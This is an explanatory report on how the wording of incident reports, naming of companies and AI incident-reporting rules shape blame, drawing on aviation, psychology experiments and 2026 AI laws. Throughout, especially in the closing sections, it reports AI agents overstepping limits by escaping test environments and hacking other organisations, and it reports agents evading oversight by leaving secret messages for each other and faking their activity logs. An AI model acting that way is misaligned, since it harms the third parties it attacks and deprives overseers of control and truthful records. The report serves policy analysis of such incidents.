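The investigators were able to describe the design decisions without waiting for the legal cases, which followed separately. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, and it later accepted liability for compensating the families of the victims of the Ethiopian crash. Prosecutors also charged one of Boeing's former test pilots, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

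### Protecting a person and protecting a company

Aviation gives its strongest protections to individuals who report, but it also protects companies to some extent. Eisenbraun writes that the aviation groups that agreed to support ASRS in 1976 did so only after the FAA had removed references to individual airlines and aircraft models from its database. Readers can't use ASRS to find out which airline has the most near misses. After an accident, however, a public report names the company with or without its consent.

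The case for protecting pilots who report mistakes applies fairly well to AI engineers who do the same. But a promise to reduce penalties for an AI company that reports on itself (a safe harbour) needs its own justification.

The best argument for leniency towards employers is that the threat of a large fine gives managers a reason to discourage an engineer from reporting, however well the law protects her personally. They may also decide not to look for failures. A regulator with few inspectors would then never hear about near misses that only the developer could have detected. Leniency might be justified if it brings those near misses to light.

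The FAA already makes this bargain with airlines. Its enforcement manual (FAA, 2007) lists a Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program separately from ASRS. An airline that discovers its own inadvertent violation can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting repair that the FAA approves. The airline is not anonymous, so the FAA knows which airline to check.

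The best argument against leniency for companies is that they can plan around it. A company decides in advance how much to spend on inspections and how much risk to accept, whereas nobody plans to misread an altitude. If a company knows that a prompt report will cancel the fine, it has less reason to prevent the violation.

The bargain can fail, as it did at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. According to the FAA, it then flew them on another 1,451 flights before completing the inspections, although the programme required it to stop. An FAA supervisor had allowed the flights. Whistleblowers within the agency exposed the case, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

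Regulators also gave up little by forgiving pilots, because they had other ways to catch them. Of about 3,300 inquiries that the FAA sent to NASA in the late 1970s, only 175 matched an ASRS report, so the waiver could rarely have prevented a penalty. Since then, some of the detection has become automatic. Recorded losses of separation in the United States rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year after the FAA introduced non-punitive reporting and, at some sites, automatic detection, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. Auditors suspected that errors had also become more common. AI regulators have no equivalent of radar and depend much more on what developers tell them.

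Organisations do not always count their own failures reliably. After the government fired most air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA repeatedly cited a fall in near midair collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, reports that a consumer group obtained the original reports under freedom of information law and found many that had never reached the FAA's database. The agency then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589, and near misses turned out to have been rising since the strike. The Danish law would have blocked the group's request. Blocking such requests is reasonable when it protects a controller's name, but harder to justify when it protects an agency's reputation.

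Under aviation's rules, a waiver would cover only some of what AI developers do. It would suit a developer that finds a fault in its monitoring software and reports it before anyone is harmed. But a pilot loses the waiver for a deliberate act or an accident, and the events behind the Hugging Face break-in would be excluded on both grounds. OpenAI restarted its tests deliberately, and the break-in was closer to an accident than to a near miss.

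## Does wording change who is held responsible?

Aviation's protections affect what people are willing to report, but they don't determine how readers interpret a published account. Psychologists have studied this interpretation by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same event. Most of these experiments concern fires, car crashes or bribery, and only a few concern AI. Other researchers have looked at what companies do after being publicly named.

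### A fire in a restaurant

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a short story about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from dinner. Half read that she ignited the napkin, toppled the candle and overturned the table. The others read that the napkin ignited, the candle toppled and the table overturned. Both versions are in the active voice. Psychologists call the first agentive, because a person is the subject of each verb, and the second non-agentive.

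The students rated Mrs Smith's blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the restaurant's $1,500 loss she should pay. On average, readers of the agentive version rated her blame at 4.83 and said she should pay $935, while readers of the other version rated it at 4.01 and said $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation (0.53 for blame and 0.52 for money). A randomly chosen reader of the agentive version would blame Mrs Smith more than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

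In a second experiment, 179 students also saw an independent panel's rating of Mrs Smith's blame as low, medium or high. Agentive wording still raised the payment students wanted from her, from $578 to $731. The panel's rating had an effect about three and a half times as large, raising the payment from $426 after a low rating to $974 after a high one.

Fausey and Boroditsky then tested the effect of wording on a famous event. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television, which he later called a "wardrobe malfunction". Among 589 people recruited online, those who read that he tore the costume gave him 39% of the blame, while those who read that the costume tore gave him 30%. The first group also wanted to fine him 53% more. Watching a video of the moment made no clear difference to the effect.

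The extra blame mainly replaced blame on chance, whose share fell from 43% to 34%. The wording did not affect the size of the fine people wanted for CBS, the broadcaster. Neither version mentioned any decision by CBS, so readers had no new reason to blame it. An account that stresses one person's actions may leave the company's share of the blame unchanged, but readers won't learn from it what the company did.

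The two versions of the restaurant story may also differ in meaning. "She flopped her napkin on the candle" suggests carelessness, while "her napkin flopped on the candle" suggests bad luck. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that readers may treat a writer's choice of words as a clue to what the writer means. That is reasonable, but the writer has still changed the readers' verdict without adding a fact they can check.

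### Repeating the experiment

The result holds up well in English. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) published their plan, then repeated the first two experiments with American adults. They again found effects of about half a standard deviation (0.58 for blame and 0.47 for money). In *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) also found that the wording affected students' judgements of blame and payment.

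When Tonković and colleagues translated the story into Croatian, the effect on blame shrank to 0.18 and the effect on money disappeared. Croatian may use non-agentive sentences more often for accidents, as Spanish and Japanese do, so readers see nothing unusual in them. Customs may also differ, and Croatian students might not expect a restaurant guest to pay for an accident, even one they consider her fault.

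Another weakness of the English replications is that they reuse the same story about a burning napkin. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, tested 13 new stories on 462 Croatian speakers aged 18 to 30. Agentive wording raised blame in four stories, by 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations. Only one result, for a story about a drone, survived a strict correction for the number of tests. Punishment did not change in any story.

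Thirteen tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce fewer than one false positive on average, so the four results are probably not all flukes. But the participants were unpaid and answered the same two questions 13 times, which may have made them more deliberate or more bored. Neither possibility explains why the story that everyone read first showed no effect, even though it had as many altered verbs as the original. Giving the 13 stories to English speakers would show whether the language or the choice of accident matters more, but nobody has done this yet.

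### Drivers, pedestrians and missing facts

News stories about traffic crashes are closer to incident reports than a story about a napkin is. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues randomly gave 999 people one of three articles about a driver who kills a pedestrian. The first had the headline "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side" and called the event an accident. The second made the driver the subject of the sentences and called the event a crash. The third kept those changes and added that three pedestrians had died on the same stretch of road, which had fast traffic and too few streetlights.

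*From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary for campaigners, reports that the driver-focused article reduced blame for the victim by 30%. However, the first article mentioned that the pedestrian wore dark clothing, and the driver-focused one did not. Readers who think dark clothes are risky at night were responding to that fact, so the 30% includes more than the effect of grammar.

The results for remedies more clearly distinguish the effect of wording from the effect of added facts. Gizmodo Australia reports that 85.3% of people who read the first article supported changes to the road, as did 85.2% of those who read the second, so putting the driver at the centre made almost no difference. Support rose to 93.4% only among people who had read about the earlier deaths and the state of the road.

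von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people. Their driver-focused article replaced "Pedestrian hit by car" with "Driver hits pedestrian", among other changes. The version with context added that the street had no crossings and that drivers often broke the speed limit there. It also removed two phrases that favoured the driver, namely that he had "overlooked" the pedestrian and that the man was on the road for unknown reasons.

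| | Usual wording | Driver-focused | Driver-focused with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Share of other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who wanted the driver to lose his licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |

The change of wording moved the driver's share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The context and the missing excuses moved it by another 6.7 points. The evidence that wording alone affected penalties is weak. Among readers who wanted the driver to lose his licence, those who read the driver-focused article even proposed a shorter ban, 2.0 years instead of 2.7.

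Von Schneidemesser and Caviola conclude that context increases support for structural changes. Support for redesigning the street rose across the three articles, from 66.9% to 69.9% and then 72.6%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The groups also differed a little in their politics, which could have affected their views on parking and speed limits. Supporters of the far-right AfD made up 27.2% of those who read the driver-focused article and 19.0% of those who read the version with context.

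Readers had to divide responsibility into shares that added up to 100%. This method suits a crash between two people but is awkward for an incident inside a company. Someone who learns that managers switched off a safety limit may hold the managers more responsible without blaming the nurse who typed the wrong dose any less. The nurse's share would still have to fall, so the results would show less blame for the nurse.

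None of these studies tested the event label separately, because the researchers changed "accident" to "crash" or "collision" at the same time as the other wording. Style guides discourage "accident" on the grounds that it makes harm sound unavoidable. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola concede that research on the English word is less clear, and that the word may have little effect on whether people think an event was preventable.

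### Softer names for the act

The effect of euphemism is easier to isolate, since a researcher can replace a single phrase. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues tested this on 1,906 Americans, who judged an action more favourably when its description used an agreeable term such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of a disagreeable one such as "torture". The effect was smaller when the description made clearer what had happened, but it did not disappear.

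In a later dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, Walker (2023) reported eight experiments with 4,828 participants. People considered both soft and harsh descriptions largely truthful and trusted speakers who used them far more than they trusted liars. A company that picks a gentle term therefore risks losing much less trust than one that makes a false statement. The same applies to the doctors in Gallagher's survey who preferred "adverse event".

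Walker also found that Democrats and Republicans trusted speakers who used their own side's loaded terms but considered those who used the other side's terms immoral and closed-minded. Partisan descriptions made the two groups disagree more about the events themselves. An investigator who borrows the vocabulary of AI companies or their critics could lose readers who would have accepted the same facts in plainer words.

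Euphemisms also soften people's judgments of corporate wrongdoing. Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, ran experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 people in total. Euphemisms made the offences seem less serious, which made people less keen to punish those responsible. The effect weakened but persisted when the researchers prompted people to translate the euphemism into plain language. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* reports that euphemisms made unethical business practices more acceptable to readers.

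This is the most direct support for the worry that soft words protect companies. But "bribe" and "fraud" name offences, so euphemisms for them conceal that someone broke the law. "Incident" or "unintended action" in an AI company's announcement may instead reflect real doubt about what happened. In Walker's experiments, the effect was strongest when people knew few details, so a soft label should influence readers more in a headline or short summary than in a technical report that lists every decision.

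### One accident, three reports

Incident reports also differ in structure. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave 93 employees of construction companies one of three reports each about the same real event, which happened on a construction project and could have caused life-changing injuries. They then asked each person for three corrective actions.

The first report was the original with identifying details removed, and it told a single story that focused on human error. Heraghty wrote the other two for the experiment. One analysed strengths and weaknesses in areas such as briefings, tools and the work environment. The other reproduced each participant's account word for word, even where the accounts conflicted, and listed the constraints the participants had faced.

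Readers of the original report proposed actions concerning the workers in 27.55% of cases, compared with 8% for the report on the system and 5.15% for the one with several accounts. Only readers of the original asked for punishment, in four of their 99 proposals. They also wrote 15 statements about what the workers should have done, more than half of the actions that focused on people.

The experiment supports part of the case for blame-free wording, because a report that describes working conditions leads people to propose changes to those conditions. But the improvement is smaller than it first appears, because even readers of the original report aimed nearly three quarters of their proposals at the system. The two new reports also contained true information that the original omitted, and Heraghty and colleagues accept that either the different facts or the different style could explain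 the results.

The distinction between a report's style and its missing facts may not matter much to an organisation that wants to prevent a repeat of an incident, because whoever writes in the style of the original report will probably also leave out the working conditions. It matters more to someone who proposes to fix existing reports by editing their language. Deleting "carelessly" from the original report will not add the missing information about the briefing or the tools.

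### When a machine is the subject

In Posavec's drone story, someone handles a drone clumsily and injures a cyclist. One version says that the operator steered the drone towards the cyclist, while the other says that the drone headed straight for the cyclist. The average blame for the operator was 5.40 out of 7 in the first version and 4.83 in the second. Posavec noticed that this was the only story in which another moving object could take over the person's role, which a drone can do more easily than a burning napkin. Posavec suggested this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

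Research on car crashes raises the same problem. Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, points out that nobody writes "person hit by hammer", and that "a pedestrian was hit by a car" is just as odd when a person is driving. She makes an exception for self-driving cars, where "the car hit a pedestrian" may be the most accurate short description. A writer who wants to identify a responsible person or company then has to add another sentence.

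In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide responsibility when an AI system is involved. They started from a portrait that sold at Christie's for more than $430,000. According to MIT Sloan, a press release said that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art". Many people had contributed to the portrait, including machine learning researchers, but the art collective that selected, printed and sold it received the money.

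Epstein and colleagues found that people who saw an AI system as more humanlike allocated responsibility differently, and that describing the system as an agent instead of a tool changed how humanlike it seemed. The agent description lowered the responsibility people assigned to the artist who had used the system and raised the responsibility they assigned to the technologist who had built it.

In Epstein's experiment, humanlike language shifted responsibility from the user to the developer, whereas critics of the word "rogue" expect it to protect the developer. If the result carries over to AI incidents, describing an agent as acting on its own would help a business that deployed it, such as PocketOS, more than the company that trained the model. It would make no difference in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI filled both roles. People may also assign blame for a break-in differently from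 credit for a painting. Still, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned in an article republished by Technology Networks as *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that treating AI as human causes problems when a system malfunctions.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports a similar pattern in eight experiments on consumers' reactions to brands that had caused harm. People reacted less negatively when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had, because they thought an algorithm had less of a mind and so was less responsible for the harm. The brand lost some of this advantage if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, or interacted with customers. A modern chatbot has all three features, so its developer should probably expect little leniency.

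Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi compared errors with different causes, not different descriptions of one error. To test the dispute over "rogue" directly, researchers could give each person one of four accounts of the Hugging Face break-in. Half would read about "rogue agents" and half about "agents". In each half, only some would be told that OpenAI had restarted the tests after an alert. People would then rate OpenAI's responsibility on a separate scale, so that a higher rating would not reduce the model's share. Judging by the experiments on car crashes, the sentence about the restart would probably affect the ratings more than the word "rogue".

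### In court and in an investigation

Participants in these experiments usually read one short text and then answer a few questions about hypothetical payments. Jurors spend days hearing two sides, each with its own wording, and have to agree on a verdict. Any of these differences could weaken the effect of a phrase, and vignettes can't show by how much.

Fausey and Boroditsky found a similar pattern in the records of London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. Courts convicted in 76% of cases where the record included "broke it" and 70% of those with "it broke". In killing cases, the figures were 65% for "killed" and 56% for "died". These differences are hard to interpret because witnesses may have chosen stronger verbs when the defendant was more obviously guilty.

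In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, and people who used such verbs tended to demand more compensation. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found that wording was also correlated with blame in more than 22,000 posts on a forum where users judge whether the writer was in the wrong. People who know they behaved badly may describe events differently, so the correlation doesn't prove that the wording influenced the users' judgments.

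In a police interview in California, a Spanish-speaking suspect said "se me cayó", roughly "it happened to me that she fell", about a woman he had been carrying on some stairs. The interpreter translated it as "I dropped her". According to Posavec, the officer took this as an admission of guilt. Much like the readers in an experiment, the officer had no other version to compare with the translation.

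A judge dismissed this concern in 2008, when opponents of same-sex marriage objected to the title of a California ballot measure because it said the measure "eliminates" a right. The judge replied that there was nothing inherently prejudicial about transitive verbs. The experiments suggest that this was too confident, at least for readers who see only a title.

Regulators and expert investigators are better protected from the influence of wording because they can demand logs and interview engineers. In both the euphemism studies and the restaurant experiment, people relied less on wording, or gave more weight to something else, when they had better information. But expertise doesn't guarantee protection, since Heraghty's construction staff knew their industry well and still responded to the style of a report. The clearest danger for experts is that they may not notice what to ask for because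 of how a report is structured.

Whether the effects are large enough to matter depends on the reader. For someone who decides a claim after reading one account, an extra $247 on a $1,500 bill is substantial. A shift of under five percentage points, as in the German study, would hardly change one person's opinion of a company, but it could matter across millions of people who read the same headline, especially if opinion is evenly divided.

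### Publishing the company's name

Naming a company adds a fact to the report. Research on naming companies also measures whether they change what they do, which is more useful than measuring questionnaire answers.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test later in 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Megvii and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM.

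To judge whether publicity had made the difference, Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The two companies' systems misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that companies fixed the problem after an audit named them, while their competitors lagged behind. But without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't rule out that they also improved, from a worse starting point. The three original companies also received their results privately before publication, which might have been enough to prompt some of them to act.

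*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) better isolates the effect of publicity. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000 in most respects, except that OSHA publicises only the first fine. Johnson could therefore compare what happened around workplaces on either side of the cutoff.

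After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres committed 73% fewer violations, and their employees suffered fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. These employers had not paid the fine themselves, but they had learned that OSHA would publicise such violations and presumably wanted to avoid similar publicity.

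Neither study tested word choice. *Gender Shades* published error rates, and OSHA's press releases named the employer, listed the violations and gave the size of the fine. Johnson compared publicity with no publicity, so OSHA could not use his result to choose between "failed to protect workers" and "did not meet the standard". The effect of naming an employer could also depend on the details published with the name, because other employers need to know what the violation was in order to avoid it.

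Another difference is that outsiders uncovered the embarrassing information in both studies. OSHA's inspectors found the violations and the researchers ran their own tests, whereas accounts of the Hugging Face break-in came mostly from the companies involved. Publishing a company's name after it reports on itself might still deter others from taking risks, but it might also deter them from reporting, and neither study can show which effect would be larger.

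## How AI incident databases and reporting rules name failures

Volunteers and researchers keep most of the public record of AI failures. The two best-known catalogues are the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Their editors work mainly from news stories and can't require companies to tell them anything. Governments can, but their reporting rules are new and apply only to events that fit a legal definition. An event outside that definition may never be written up for anyone to read, whereas participants in the experiments on wording all read some account of the event.

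### How the databases define an incident

The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". The words "alleged" and "implicated" leave open whether the harm happened and whether the AI caused it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the editors don't define harm strictly and ask contributors only for a "plausible argument" that it occurred.

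Each entry has separate fields for the developer, the deployer and the groups allegedly harmed. The website joins these fields into a sentence of the form "Alleged: A developed an AI system deployed by B, which harmed C". Readers therefore learn which companies to question, provided the news stories named them. But the sentence attributes the harm to the system rather than to the companies that developed and deployed it.

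For the erased database at PocketOS, Anthropic and Cursor would both count as developers, because each made part of the system. PocketOS would be the deployer and also one of the harmed parties. No field would cover the cloud provider, which accepted the access token. Decisions have no field either, so the fields for the Hugging Face break-in could list OpenAI as developer and deployer without mentioning that it restarted the tests. A reader would have to find that in the attached news stories.

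AIAAIC counts a sudden disruption or crisis as an incident if it "becomes public" and has caused or might cause harm. A break-in that the companies involved kept secret would therefore not count, however much damage it did. The word "controversies" in AIAAIC's name covers disputes about systems that work as intended. For example, if parents object to face recognition in a school even though the software has never misidentified a child, an editor can record the dispute without calling it a failure.

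The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Under the Princeton proposal described earlier, by contrast, the Hugging Face break-in would be an "AI model hazard" even though the agents had already broken into another company. But the OECD's wording helps anyone who wants companies named, because development and use are things that people do. An incident can therefore begin with a careless decision to release a model that then works as designed.

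The AI Incident Database also hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. One of them, from MIT, classifies events by whether a human or an AI caused them and whether they were intentional. Anyone who used it for the Hugging Face break-in would have to settle the dispute over "rogue" agents by choosing from these preset categories.

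### Who responds when a failure becomes public

Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study who answers for AI failures. They downloaded it in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, mostly from the media. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known, and whether they were the same. They also sorted the harmed parties into eight overlapping groups, including users, employees, organisations and prominent people.

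They then examined the 48 incidents (5% of the total) with at least one report that editors had tagged as a response. A report counts as a response only if it contains a direct public acknowledgement of the incident, normally from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system. Finally, they compared incidents that drew responses with similar ones that did not.

Accountability was no better when the responsible parties were identifiable. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. The strongest demands for a response and for new laws followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes. When someone acknowledged harm, organisations tended to get a more substantial response than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. Richards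 and colleagues call the evidence for this last pattern tentative.

These results are weaker evidence against accountable wording than they seem. The database names a company and usually records no response, but the company may have fixed the fault quietly or paid the victim in a confidential settlement, and editors began tagging responses only in 2023. The sample also consists of whatever journalists covered and contributors submitted. Deepfakes may have led to calls for legislation because there was no company to complain to.

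The workplace safety regulator's press releases, by contrast, had a measurable effect on other employers, whom the agency could also inspect and fine. An entry in a volunteer-run database carries no such threat, so a lack of response to it is weak evidence of what would happen if a regulator published the same name.

The database's founders modelled it on aviation and hoped that engineers would learn from one another's mistakes. Critics reply that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail. Richards and colleagues mention an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher used public documents to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. This was possible because official investigators had published what they found inside the company.

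### Which failures companies must report

The European Union's AI Act uses the label "serious incident". The label covers only incidents and malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment, so it excludes near misses.

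Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. The Commission's reporting form covers what went wrong with "the system", so a company can complete it fully without describing any decision by its managers. The EU's AI Act also requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential.

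California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
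- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The wording of these categories favors developers. "Loss of control" does not specify who lost control, and the deception category refers to techniques used "against the frontier developer", which makes the company sound like the victim of its own product.

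Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to give a cause. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that these reports are exempt from public records requests. The state instead publishes an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

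SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, as aviation does with voluntary reports, but does not require a public investigation like the one that follows an aviation accident. If an AI model killed someone in California, the law would require the developer to tell the state, but would not require anyone to tell the public why it happened.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An earlier version of the New York law instead tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, though it also counted some events that only raised the risk of such harm.

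All three state laws require developers of the most advanced models to report, but not businesses like PocketOS that only use an agent. In response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) ask in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent reporting that also covers agents and freely downloadable models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that downloadable models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Large developers might not know about such an attack, and so might not report it.

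Matias and Zhang also write that OpenAI's researchers "conducted a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards". This wording is accountable because it names the people who acted and what they failed to do. It is also a judgement that regulators could not ask a company to make about itself in an official form on the first day.

### "Control incidents" and the AI as source

Federal agencies chose a different label in October 2026, when the American standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It uses "super intelligence", or SI, now the government's preferred term for advanced AI. An "SI control incident" occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator imposed, even if nobody outside the company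 is harmed.

A footnote distinguishes this from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the SI system is the "source". NIST staff had drawn a similar line in May, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks in which AI is the "object" from misuse and malfunctions in which it is the "subject".

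Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with the company's decisions, so they would have reason to dislike the term "source". Under the guidance, it is a control incident when an agent exploits a weakness that a person introduced by mistake. If an engineer leaves a test network connected to the internet and an agent uses the connection to attack another company, the agent is the source of the incident, and the engineer's mistake and whatever caused it become background.

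The rest of the guidance partly makes up for this, because it recommends practices for the company to carry out, including limiting what agents can access, keeping evidence and strengthening containment before restarting. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance also recommends involving executives more in decisions to pause or restart a project, after they have heard about the risks. An investigator could then ask those executives about a restart like OpenAI's.

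"Uninstructed" is also a better word than "unintended" or "misaligned", because an investigator can check an agent's instructions without establishing what anyone wanted, or whether the model wanted anything. The agencies define the word to exclude actions that an attacker directed, so an agent that obeys malicious text hidden on a web page counts as following instructions. This separates attacks from failures of control, but it might also draw attention away from a company that neglected to filter out malicious text.

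The guidance advises companies to notify the government, coordinate with affected parties and share information publicly. It also tells each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, so the company decides which actions are "significant".

Other federal rules cover AI failures only incidentally. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly traded companies must disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that notices alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed.

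This may change. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting them.

### An event below the threshold

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for the news site Mission Local that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The break-in killed and injured nobody, so the deception category was the most plausible fit. Some evidence supported it, since METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills,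 not to provoke deception. But the deception also had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and people can reasonably disagree about whether agents hunting for test answers did that.

A late amendment to SB 53 narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

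In Europe, OpenAI reported the same event to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, since the break-in arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

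| Record or rule | Label | Must harm have occurred? | Does the Hugging Face break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | No, near harm is enough | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Incident | No, but the event must be public | Yes |
| OECD | AI incident | Yes | Yes, if it harmed property or breached protected rights |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Yes | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for some deception | No, according to state officials |
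| US guidance of October 2026 | SI control incident | No | Yes, but reporting is voluntary |

The break-in therefore may not count as an incident under the definitions that require reporting, although it does under the others. Legislators have a reason to set high thresholds, because a vague duty backed by fines would produce many cautious, uninformative reports. But Fischer and Presta find that none of the several breakouts by AI agents so far has clearly met the American states' definition. According to Johnson, some researchers at the leading developers think that hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer of 2026.

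Without a clear duty to report incidents, companies choose when to disclose them. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

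An event can also fall below the reporting threshold and still lead to a lawsuit. One California state office had found no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. But in November 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### Proposals for more candid reports

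GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published two months after the break-in became public, proposes closing these gaps. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its source, and plan repairs. Someone would check that developers carried out those repairs. Governments would also test safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

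Independent investigations would probably make the wording of incident reports more accountable than any rule about vocabulary would, because a company that writes its own report chooses which decisions to mention. The finding about Boeing's training and oversight came from outside the company, and a researcher who drew 24 lessons from a self-driving car crash relied on official investigators. GovAI points out that European law doesn't require an independent investigation even after a company reports an incident.

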